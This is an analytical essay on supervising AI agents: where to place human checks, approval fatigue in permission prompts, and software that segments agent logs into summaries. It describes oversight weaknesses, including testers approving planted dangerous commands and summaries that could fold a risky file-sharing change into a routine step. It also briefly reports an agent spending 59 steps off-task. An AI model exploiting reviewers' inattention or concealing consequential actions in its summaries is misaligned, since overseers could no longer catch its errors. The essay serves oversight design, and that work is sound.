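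### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out how to place checks so that a task takes as little time as possible. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks each. In one task, much like the receipts example, the agent had to turn scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and email it.

Participants checked every action in the first task and only the finished result in the other four. Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end. One of them also disliked checking every step and would rather have done the task themselves. Participants missed errors in 5 of the 40 trials. In three of those, they noticed that something was wrong but didn't find the first error.

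Most people first checked the current result. If it was wrong, they went back to the last point they knew was right and inspected the actions from there until they found the first error. They then told the agent what to correct, and the agent redid that action and everything after it.

The model puts a time on each part of this pattern. Suppose that a task has N actions, that the reviewer has confirmed the first i of them, and that the next check comes after action j. If the times are the same for every action, the expected time to finish the task is

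T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ Q(e) × [(e − i)d + f + (j − e + 1)r + V(e − 1)]

The sum covers every position e, from i + 1 to j, where the first error could be.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | The time it takes to confirm the work at the check |
| P × V(j) | The chance that every action since the last check was right, times the time still needed after action j |
| Q(e) | The chance that action e is the first wrong one |
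| (e − i)d | The time spent searching for the error, at d per action inspected |
| f | The time it takes to tell the agent what to correct |
| (j − e + 1)r | The time the agent takes to redo the wrong action and those after it, at r per action |
| V(e − 1) | The time still needed from the last correct action |

V always stands for the time needed with the best choice of later checks. The full version lets the times and the agent's reliability differ from one action to the next. The first run of the actions doesn't appear, because it takes the same time wherever the checks are.

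The calculation starts at the end of the task. Once the reviewer has confirmed the last action, no review time remains, so V(N) is zero. With one action left, the only possible check is after that action, which gives V(N − 1). The software moves back one action at a time, compares every possible position for the next check and keeps the one that takes the least time. When it reaches the start, it has a complete schedule of checks. If the agent changes its plan, the software can repeat the calculation for the remaining actions.

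Zhou and colleagues leave out correction time, f, when deciding where to place checks, because someone has to correct every error eventually. This is reasonable if a correction takes the same time whether it is made early or late, but a reviewer who has forgotten what the agent was doing may need longer.

### Two actions worked by hand

To keep the arithmetic simple, we use our own example of a task with two actions, which does not come from the paper. It leaves out correction time, sets every other duration to 1 unit, and gives each action a 90 per cent chance of being right.

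Once the reviewer has confirmed action 1, only action 2 remains. Checking it takes 1 unit of time. One time in ten, the reviewer finds an error, spends 1 unit inspecting the action, waits 1 unit while the agent redoes it, and then checks it again. The expected time from this point, V(1), is therefore 1 + 0.1 × (2 + V(1)), so V(1) is about 1.33 units.

With a single check at the end, the time from the start has three parts:

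- The check itself takes 1 unit.
- Action 1 is wrong with probability 0.1. The reviewer inspects one action, the agent redoes both, and the task is back at the start.
- Action 1 is right and action 2 is wrong with probability 0.09. The reviewer inspects two actions, the agent redoes one, and 1.33 units remain.

This gives V(0) = 1 + 0.1 × (3 + V(0)) + 0.09 × (3 + 1.33), or 1.88 units. With a check after each action, the first check takes 1 unit. Nine times out of ten, 1.33 units then remain. Otherwise, the check is followed by one inspection, one repeated action and a return to the start. The total is 2.67 units, so the extra check takes more time than it saves.

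| Chance that each action is right | One check at the end | A check after each action |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.08 | 2.06 |
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 62% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8.0 |

At 50 per cent, the other schedule becomes the better choice, because the agent too often performs action 2 on top of a faulty action 1 and has to redo it. The two schedules take equally long at about 62 per cent.

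In a longer task, an early error can spoil more work. Zhou and colleagues calculated the best schedule of checks for an image-editing task of 16 actions, assuming that a check took 10 seconds, inspecting an action took 3 and redoing one took 10. When each action had a 70 per cent chance or less of being right, the best schedule had a check after nearly every action. The number of checks began to fall rapidly above 80 per cent, and at 99 per cent only the one at the end remained, so a more reliable agent needs fewer checks if time is the only concern. When four actions in the middle were made less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around those actions.

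### Three simulated tasks

The main experiment tested these schedules on 48 people from a university community. They supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. The researchers simulated the agent so they could set its speed and choose where it would make errors. Each person did every task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end, and had one further trial in which the agent made no error.

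| Task | Actions | Assumed reliability per action | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54 per cent. They saved about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5 per cent, since reviewers had found nothing at the earlier checks and the agent had little to redo.

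Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 per cent) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end. One participant who had only the final check felt confused because "I don't know which step to check." With intermediate checks, each confirmation took 38 per cent less time on average because people had to consider only the latest actions.

The 13.54 per cent saving is probably too high for ordinary use, even for an agent with the assumed reliability. About a third of that agent's runs would contain no error, and extra checks would only add time to them. In the experiment, six of every seven trials contained an error, and the main comparison appears to leave out the error-free trials, since its 144 pairs match 48 people each doing three tasks both ways. If a third of runs had no error and the extra checks made those runs 4.5 per cent slower, as they did with late errors,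 the overall saving would be closer to 7.5 per cent.

The experiment also compared multiple checks with a single check. It didn't include a check after every action, and both conditions listed every action on its own line, so it doesn't directly show how many lines a summary should have. Zhou and colleagues did simulate other schedules by placing checks at random, 5,000 times for each frequency. Very few checks led to a lot of repeated work, and very many took too long to answer. The best random schedules were only slightly slower than the calculated one. This suggests that a designer who gets the number of checks about right can move each one to the nearest step boundary without adding much time. But the simulation makes the same assumptions as the model, including that reviewers recognise every error when asked to confirm the work.

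Real reviewers don't catch every error. Even in the eight-person study, participants missed some, and people in the third Magentic-UI study accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. A mistaken confirmation can make matters worse, because everything before it counts as correct in the model and the reviewer doesn't go back to check it. The model also treats everything after an error as wrong. That is reasonable for the totals in the receipts task, which depend on the receipts, but not for the downloads. If the agent picks the wrong receipt at action 4, the one from action 6 may still be fine, and redoing it would waste time.

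### Whose time the checks save

A task can get shorter without the reviewer doing less work. In the experiment, intermediate checks saved 36 seconds per trial, but nearly all of that was time spent waiting for the agent. On average, the agent's work took up 78 per cent of the time, confirming 13 per cent and searching for errors 9 per cent. The checks reduced searching by 17 per cent, or about 4 seconds per trial. Participants also spent more time confirming in total, so their own work fell by less than 4 seconds and may even have increased.

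Waiting matters to someone who watches the agent, but many people start an agent so that they can do something else. They may prefer one long review at the end to several short ones during a meeting. In the experiment, 77 per cent of participants disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow, but they had no other work to interrupt. A real agent could also sit idle until its user came back to answer a check, and the formula doesn't include that delay. Redone work still costs money when nobody is watching, because the provider charges for each model call.

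The lines in a summary affect how long the reviewer spends at each check. Zhou and colleagues suggest that grouping actions into larger steps could make the search for an error much faster. If the error is equally likely to be in any of 16 actions, checking them in order takes 8.5 inspections on average, while checking the halfway point, then the middle of the faulty half, and so on takes only four. This works only if the reviewer can tell from a later state that something earlier went wrong. They could do that with a missing receipt but probably not with the change of access, which leaves the result looking right.

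### Errors that the agent can't redo

The model counts only time and assumes that redoing work fully repairs a mistake. In the receipts task, the agent can correct a wrong total and send another message, but the first message has already gone out.

In the two-action example, suppose that action 1 enters a total, action 2 sends it, and sending a wrong total does H units of damage, where one unit is the time it takes to answer a check. At 90 per cent reliability, an agent with only a final check sends a wrong total 0.11 times per task on average, counting repeated attempts. A check after action 1 prevents this and adds 0.79 units of time. The extra check is therefore worthwhile once H exceeds about 7 units, and most people would consider sending the accounts office a wrong figure worse than answering seven checks.

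Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest adding factors such as money and risk to the formula, and requiring checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the software estimates the agent to be. These checks have to come before the action, because a reviewer who confirms the work after action 10 finds the file already open to anyone with the link.

Participants also wanted more checks on important tasks and fewer on trivial ones. But people can misjudge which tasks need checks. Many considered the shopping task trivial, although agents often failed at it, so the model's checks might have seemed excessive.

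### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Permission prompts already require reviewers to make many decisions. Checks in the experiment covered several actions, which usually included an error, but a permission prompt often concerns a single harmless command.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 per cent by August. Auto mode replaces most prompts with an automatic check, and both articles use the approval rate to argue for it. The earlier article describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

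A high approval rate could equally mean that people read every prompt and found nearly all harmless. Anthropic accepts that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands. The rate also covers only the requests that reach users. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

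To tell whether people approve requests out of inattention or because the requests are harmless, researchers need to know which requests were harmful. They could have independent experts judge a random sample of the approved commands, or plant a harmful request and see whether people reject it more often than the others. Attentive people would approve nearly all the harmless requests and few of the harmful ones, while people who click by habit would approve both at about the same rate.

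Anthropic reports an experiment of the second kind, with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so most of them were recognisable as dangerous. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

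This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. But it comes from a company promoting its own product, and the testers were working in a test environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own files. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is also harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

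The experiment also shows that a rejection rate is a poor measure of caution. If users rejected only unwanted commands and caught 13.6 per cent of them, as the testers did, a 3 per cent rejection rate would mean that 22 per cent of all requests were unwanted. That seems far too high. Users must either catch more than the testers did or reject many harmless requests for other reasons, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach.

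People are more willing to say no to some other questions. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan covers many actions and explains their purpose, so it gives people more to think about but also more to disagree with. The higher rejection rate therefore doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. It does show that people don't approve everything an agent proposes, which is a reason to ask a few substantial questions instead of many small ones, as long as the questions name the consequential actions.

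### Getting used to warnings

The testers' behaviour may be explained by habituation, in which people respond less to something as they meet it repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that someone who sees a warning forms a mental model of it. When a similar warning appears, the brain matches it to the model and the person pays less attention to what is on the screen.

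Their first experiment used brain scans and eye tracking to measure how people responded to repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week, recovering only partly between one day and the next. The researchers also tested warnings that kept changing their appearance, by adding a symbol, turning the background red, jiggling or growing larger. Attention to these fell much more slowly.

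The second experiment measured what people did outside a laboratory over three weeks. Participants installed apps on their mobile devices and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. By the end, people who saw ordinary warnings heeded them much less, while people whose warnings changed appearance still heeded them at a high rate.

At least part of the decline must come from how familiar the warning looks, because people heeded the warnings for longer when their appearance changed. People in both groups could have learned that the warnings never led to harm and sensibly ignored them, so that can't easily explain the difference between the groups.

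Earlier studies of single sessions also found that people miss changes in familiar messages. In one cited by Vance and colleagues, people saw a message many times in quick succession, and only 14 per cent noticed at once when its contents changed. Similarly, the experiment with paid testers showed a dangerous command in the same kind of prompt as dozens of harmless ones.

None of these studies tested summaries of an agent's work, and people have to respond to a warning but not to a line in a list. Habituation is therefore stronger evidence against asking reviewers for frequent decisions than against adding lines to a summary. It also gives only limited support for redesigning the prompts. A red background may make people look at the prompt again, but they still have to understand the command. If harmless prompts change appearance as often as dangerous ones, the design doesn't help people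 tell them apart.

### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience, many stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does from a user's instruction until it next stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

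This is reassuring only if the interruptions came at the right moments, and the figures don't show that they did. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because users already had the help they needed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. Users who don't like working with agents probably stop before their 750th session, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

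Still, if people move from approving to watching, they rely more on the list of steps. A permission prompt shows a command even if the summary omits it. Without prompts, users can interrupt only over what they see on the screen, and the people who complained about "Read 3 files" could no longer see which files the agent had read. Asking users for fewer decisions can therefore make it more important to give some actions their own line.

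### Asking less often

An agent can protect reviewers' attention by asking only about the actions that matter most. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its public API appear irreversible. The estimate relies on Claude's reading of individual actions, with little information about the systems around them. If the estimate is roughly right, asking only before irreversible actions would remove almost all of the reviewer's decisions. It would also skip action 10, which the user can reverse, so a rule based on consequences would have to ask somewhat more often.

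The testers' results suggest that even a crude filter could help. Suppose that the number of prompts caused the catch rate to fall from 17 per cent early on to 5 per cent later, and that shorter sessions would keep it at 17 per cent. Software that asked about only three in ten of the dangerous commands would then lead people to catch as many as they do when it asks about everything. It would still be a poor safeguard, because it would miss the other seven in ten, and 17 per cent is a low catch rate even with few prompts. Like the rare targets in luggage X-rays, dangerous requests might also be easier to notice if they made up a larger share of what people saw.

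In the receipts task, OpenAI's guidance would let the agent ask once, after action 9, about both opening the file and sending the link. The reviewer could also check the receipts and totals at that stop, while they are still easy to correct.

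## Can software find the boundaries and the actions that matter?

To ask its one question after action 9, an agent's software has to detect that a step ends there and that the next actions are serious. To vary the tolerance along the log, the software likewise has to estimate how likely each gap is to be a boundary and how much harm each action could do.

### Cutting where the work repeats

Companies that automate office work often start from recordings of what their employees click and type, and must find the routines in them. *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs* (Leno, Augusto and colleagues, 2020) does this by looking for loops. If a clerk fills in the same form for one student after another, the clerk keeps returning to the "New Record" button, and each return suggests that one pass has ended and the next has begun.

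The method first removes whatever changes between passes, such as the student's name, and keeps the application and the button or field. It then builds a graph of which action follows which, finds the links that lead back to the start of a loop, and cuts the recording there. It discards anything between two passes as noise.

In the receipts task, the agent twice opens a message and downloads its receipt, so this method would find two short segments in actions 3 to 6. Nothing else repeats, so the method would discard the other eight actions, including the change of access. That makes sense when the goal is to find work worth automating, but a reviewer often cares most about something the agent did only once.

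Leno and colleagues' method recovered every segment exactly on nine artificial logs. They also recorded a team member transferring student records 50 times and filling in reimbursement requests 50 times. The method found the right number of segments in each recording, with small errors in their contents. When the researchers interleaved the two recordings, it found only 50 segments instead of 100. It merged the passes in pairs because it couldn't detect the boundary between one task and the other when they alternated regularly, like steps in one longer loop.

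Two university employees then recorded themselves processing scholarship applications in their usual way. The method found five variants of the routine in one recording, and the employee who made it confirmed that they were correct. It found no correct routine in the other, because that employee kept switching between worksheets just to look at them. An agent that often goes back to check a page could cause the same problem.

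Software can find boundaries without relying on repetition if someone tells it which actions complete a piece of work. *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation* (de Leoni, Khan and Agostinelli, 2025) cuts the log after each completing action and then groups similar pieces. It tests this on the same nine artificial logs after randomly deleting some actions and inserting others, and reports more accurate results than earlier methods, especially on the damaged logs. The rule can still merge two pieces of work if the completing action between them is missing, or split one piece if a completing action turns up in the middle.

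Suppose downloading, saving and sending count as completing actions in the receipts task. The software then cuts after actions 4, 6 and 9. It adds a false boundary between the two downloads and misses the boundary after action 10, so the change of access ends up in the same step as the message to accounts. Adding "change sharing settings" to the list would fix the missed boundary, but someone has to know beforehand that such changes matter.

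### Grouping actions by purpose

Newer methods use a language model to infer the purpose of each action, so they can group work that happens only once. Jiang and colleagues use a language model to build both of their levels, which are single changes of state and activities with one local aim. The model processes the log in a different direction for each level.

The model searches for changes of state backward from the end of the log. A group of events that changes a file or other object ends when the object reaches its new state, and only later events confirm that it did. For example, a typed total may look finished until the agent goes back to correct it. The model searches for activities forward from the beginning, because an activity starts when someone adopts an aim, and the clues to that come from earlier events. If the agent has just downloaded the last receipt, opening a spreadsheet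 probably starts a new activity.

A further stage sorts the activities into tasks, which people may interrupt and resume. For each task, the software keeps a short summary and a list of names that help identify it, such as those of files, projects and people. It adds each activity to the task that fits best or starts a new task. This can produce too many tasks, because an aim may change gradually or a long interruption may separate related work. A final pass therefore compares all the tasks and merges those with the same objective.

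To test the sorting, Jiang and colleagues cut recordings of people at work into two, three or four parts each and shuffled together the parts of up to 15 recordings. They scored the results against the true grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how far two groupings put the same pairs of activities together, corrected for chance. The average score was 0.974, where 1 is perfect. The mean error in the number of tasks rose from 0.29 with two parts per recording to 0.50 with three and 0.64 with four.

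These results are very good, but they measure how well software sorts activities into tasks, not how well it places the boundaries between steps. Software could put all 12 actions of the receipts task in a single activity and still get a perfect score, because they all belong to the same task.

Most errors at this level came from splitting too much. In a hand-coded sample whose categories add up to 1,000 decisions, 129 were errors. In 68 of these, the software had turned one phase of a task, such as cleaning data before an analysis, into a separate task. About a third of those 68 involved workers who had switched to something personal, which arguably does deserve a separate entry. In another 25, the software mistook the recording program's own operations for tasks.

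The pattern is different one level down, among activities, which are closer in size to the steps of a summary. Jiang and colleagues traced faults in the finished accounts back to the stage that caused them. Segmentation errors affected about 6 per cent of the objectives in the accounts, and the main one was an activity that combined two intentions. Later stages couldn't repair this error because the software never divides an activity again, whereas the merging pass can rejoin tasks that the software has split too far.

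This is a practical reason to split activity into small steps first and merge them later. The software could keep each change of state separate and rate its consequences before deciding which changes to combine. If it merges first, it may have to rate "Share the spreadsheet with accounts" as a whole, after the description has lost the detail that matters.

The size of the groups also depends heavily on what designers ask for. Jiang and colleagues compared three methods on the same 38 recordings: their own, an existing tool for summarising workflows, and prompting a model once for the complete structure. A language model judged the results.

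| Method | Groups per recording | Groups of a suitable size | Groups with well-supported boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow summary | 107 | 18% | 64% |
| Single prompt | 4 | 97% | 37% |
| Full method of Jiang and colleagues | 20 | 87% | 67% |

The workflow summary over-segments badly, while the single prompt produces only four groups. Nearly all of them pass the size check, but most begin or end at points the recording doesn't support, so a short list can look sensible even when its boundaries are wrong.

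Even with the full method, a third of the groups failed the boundary check. When a second language model did the check, about a sixth failed. Human annotators scored other parts of the results but not the boundaries.

Boundaries were worst where the work went badly. The first judge accepted 79 per cent of groups in straightforward stretches, but about 60 per cent where people were correcting errors and 55 per cent where they were repeating themselves unnecessarily. These stretches produce no clear result to mark where they end. Error correction was also common, occurring in 89 per cent of the recordings. A reviewer reading an agent's log would probably want these parts to be described most accurately.

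Jiang and colleagues did not test the segmentation on agents' logs. They skipped this stage for the coding agents in their study and treated each tool call and its result as one activity.

### How often software agrees with people

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues provide a more direct test, because ten of their 30 hand-labelled logs came from agents. The language model in their MAP system labelled each action with a method, such as "open" or "edit", and its labels matched the human annotator's for an average of 79.5 per cent of the actions in a log.

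| Logs | Number | Average actions per log | Agreement on method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 10 | 53 | 82.6% |
| Blind people using a screen reader | 5 | 65 | 81.6% |
| An agent doing tasks from the same set | 5 | 62 | 93.0% |
| AgentSynth, synthetic agent runs | 5 | 196 | 63.4% |
| AgentNet, human demonstrations | 5 | 40 | 73.9% |

Agreement differed by 30 points between the two groups of agent logs. AgentSynth's logs are much longer, and they involve applications outside the dataset that the researchers used to develop their list of methods. AgentNet's logs also come from outside that dataset, and agreement on them was low even though they were the shortest, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. However, each group has only five logs. Within the AgentSynth group, agreement had a standard deviation of about 40 points, so it must have been far below 63 per cent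 on some logs.

These percentages show that a reviewer can't assume a summary's steps are the ones a person would have chosen, especially for a long run in an unfamiliar application. They don't count misplaced boundaries, since one misplaced boundary can change the label of a dozen actions or of only one.

Understanding each action better may not improve the grouping much. MAP made errors at the method level for 37.3 per cent of the actions whose immediate effect it had labelled correctly and for 36.2 per cent of those it had labelled incorrectly. (These figures pool all the actions, so long logs count for more than they do in the averages above.)

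MAP's merges outnumbered its splits two to one, perhaps partly because of its instructions. The model must not start a new segment for a change of menu, a check, a correction, a retry or a pause, and it must keep setup, recovery and confirmation with the procedure they support. These rules suit comparisons of how different people do the same task, but they can hide what a reviewer needs to see. If an agent fails to email a spreadsheet, gives anyone with the link access to the file and sends the link instead, the change of access counts as recovery and is hidden in a segment about sending the spreadsheet.

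### When the software has a list of steps

Software can find boundaries and important actions more easily if it is given a list of the expected steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 305 computer tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals each. A language model broke each task into subgoals, and people checked and corrected the list. Annotators then marked which subgoal each action in the agents' runs served, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the action made progress towards it and whether the action completed it.

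The annotators produced 67,264 labels. At four per action, that is about 55 actions per task, or six per subgoal. At the same rate, a log of 78 actions would have about 13 steps. Fewer than 2 per cent of the actions served more than one subgoal, so actions rarely belong on both sides of a boundary. But Wang and colleagues excluded tasks whose subgoals didn't depend on one another in sequence, and boundaries may be less clear in ordinary work.

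They also tested whether language models could replace the annotators. The table gives scores for the largest and smallest versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both at their highest reasoning setting, and for a human reviewer who labelled the runs independently. Each score is the average of the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers, so the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one.

| Question about each action | Human reviewer | GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) |
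|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it serve? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Does the action make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

Both models match actions to subgoals almost as well as a person, and they are nearly as good at recognising when a subgoal is complete. An agent that follows an agreed plan could use such a model to keep its summary in line with the plan. This would also be cheap, since labelling one run cost about 5 cents with the smallest model and 82 cents with the largest.

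However, the models had the list of subgoals and the whole run before they answered. They didn't have to decide what the steps were, as a summary of an unplanned run must, or label an action before seeing what followed, as a live display must.

A list of subgoals, like a list of requirements, can leave out things the user didn't ask for. The change of access serves the subgoal of sending the totals, so a model can correctly group the change under that subgoal, and the list may not mention it.

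The same can happen with wasted or irrelevant work. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. A summary that listed only the completed subgoals would look normal.

### Judging how serious an action is

Software can usually identify what an action changed on the screen. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found 87.3 per cent agreement with human annotators on an action's immediate effect, such as opening, closing or moving something. But whether that effect is serious often depends on facts outside the action.

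An agent that deletes a folder called "results" could be tidying up a folder it created ten minutes earlier for a trial run, or deleting the only copy of a month's measurements, which may be the most serious action in the log. The command is the same in both cases. Software can look for an earlier action that created the folder, which would show that the agent was tidying up. But it may have no way to tell from the log whether a backup exists.

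Some methods leave out context needed for such a judgement. Leno and colleagues remove the values that people enter, so a sharing setting of "accounts only" could look the same as "anyone with the link". MAP works without the task description, so it can't compare an action with what the user requested. Neither method was meant to rate harm, but a designer who reused one to divide a log would have to restore this information before rating the actions.

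Wang and colleagues' results give some idea of how well models judge an action in context. On their question about progress, which is close to asking whether an action was off task, the largest model scored about 19 points below the human reviewer. Some cases are open to argument. For example, an agent that adds a feature to a program and introduces a bug has made progress in one sense but not in another.

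The models also flagged too few subgoals as impossible. People answered "not feasible" in 15.3 per cent of cases. The largest model did so in only 9.7 per cent with no reasoning, and in even fewer, 5.1 per cent, at its highest reasoning setting. An action can be off task without being harmful, and a harmful action, such as the change of access, can make excellent progress, so these results are only indirect evidence about rating consequences. They do show that a model can be very good at sorting actions but much worse at judging them.

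The automatic permission check in Claude Code does a task closer to this one. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, so the check might do worse on an action that looks ordinary, such as a change to a sharing setting. The figure also doesn't measure how often the check flags harmless actions, and a rating that often does so would add many unnecessary lines to a summary.

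### What false alarms do to the list

Serious actions are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false flags than correct ones. If 0.8 per cent of agents' actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates, a log of 78 actions contains about 0.6 irreversible actions on average. Suppose the software flags 89 per cent of them and gives each flagged action its own step.

A missed action adds 297 seconds, as in the earlier example. A false alarm in the middle of a routine step splits the step into three, which adds two lines and six seconds of reading. The false-alarm rates in the table are invented.

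| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms per log | Share of flags that are correct | Expected loss per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 42% | 25 seconds |
| 5% | 3.9 | 13% | 44 seconds |
| 20% | 15.5 | 3% | 113 seconds |

For comparison, a short summary that hid every irreversible action would lose about 185 seconds per log. One line per action would add 68 lines to a ten-step summary and lose about 204 seconds. On these assumptions, a varying tolerance loses less time than either fixed choice, even with a poor rating.

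This advantage holds only if reviewers keep reading the flagged lines. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, seven out of eight flags are wrong. Reviewers who notice this may start skipping flagged lines, which would make the software's correct flags much less useful than calculated.

A designer could try to reduce the remaining misses by having the software split whenever it is in doubt. Each extra percentage point of irreversible actions caught would save about 1.9 seconds per log, while each extra point of false alarms would add about 4.6. Because only 11 points of misses remain, the change would add more time than it saves if the false-alarm rate rose by more than about 4.4 points, even if the software then caught every irreversible action. A little extra splitting can help, but splitting whenever in doubt soon makes the list long again.

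The software can instead keep a doubtful action in its step and name it in the description, as in "Share the spreadsheet with accounts (opened to anyone with the link)". If the extra words take one second to read, a false alarm takes up one second of the reader's time instead of six. The false-alarm rate could then rise by up to 26 points before the added reading time outweighed the benefit of catching every remaining action. The practical limit is lower, because ten lines with 15 or more such additions would be hard to read. But naming doubtful actions still adds much less reading time than splitting them off, and it doesn't break up the operation they belong to. The software can save separate steps for actions it is fairly sure are serious.

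Neither approach helps when the software misclassifies an action as routine with high confidence, and the same error can affect every part of a summary. A model that treats the change of access as only preparation for sending a link may merge the change with the message, rate it as harmless and leave it out of the description. The calculation above allows for errors only in the rating, so it doesn't include this risk.

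A fixed list of actions that the summary must name would reduce the risk, because it doesn't depend on the model's view of what the agent was trying to do. The list could start with the actions that already need permission. The summary would then include some harmless deletions, and it would miss reads of the wrong file and actions hidden inside a script. But it would include the change of access in the receipts task even if the software treated that change as preparation.
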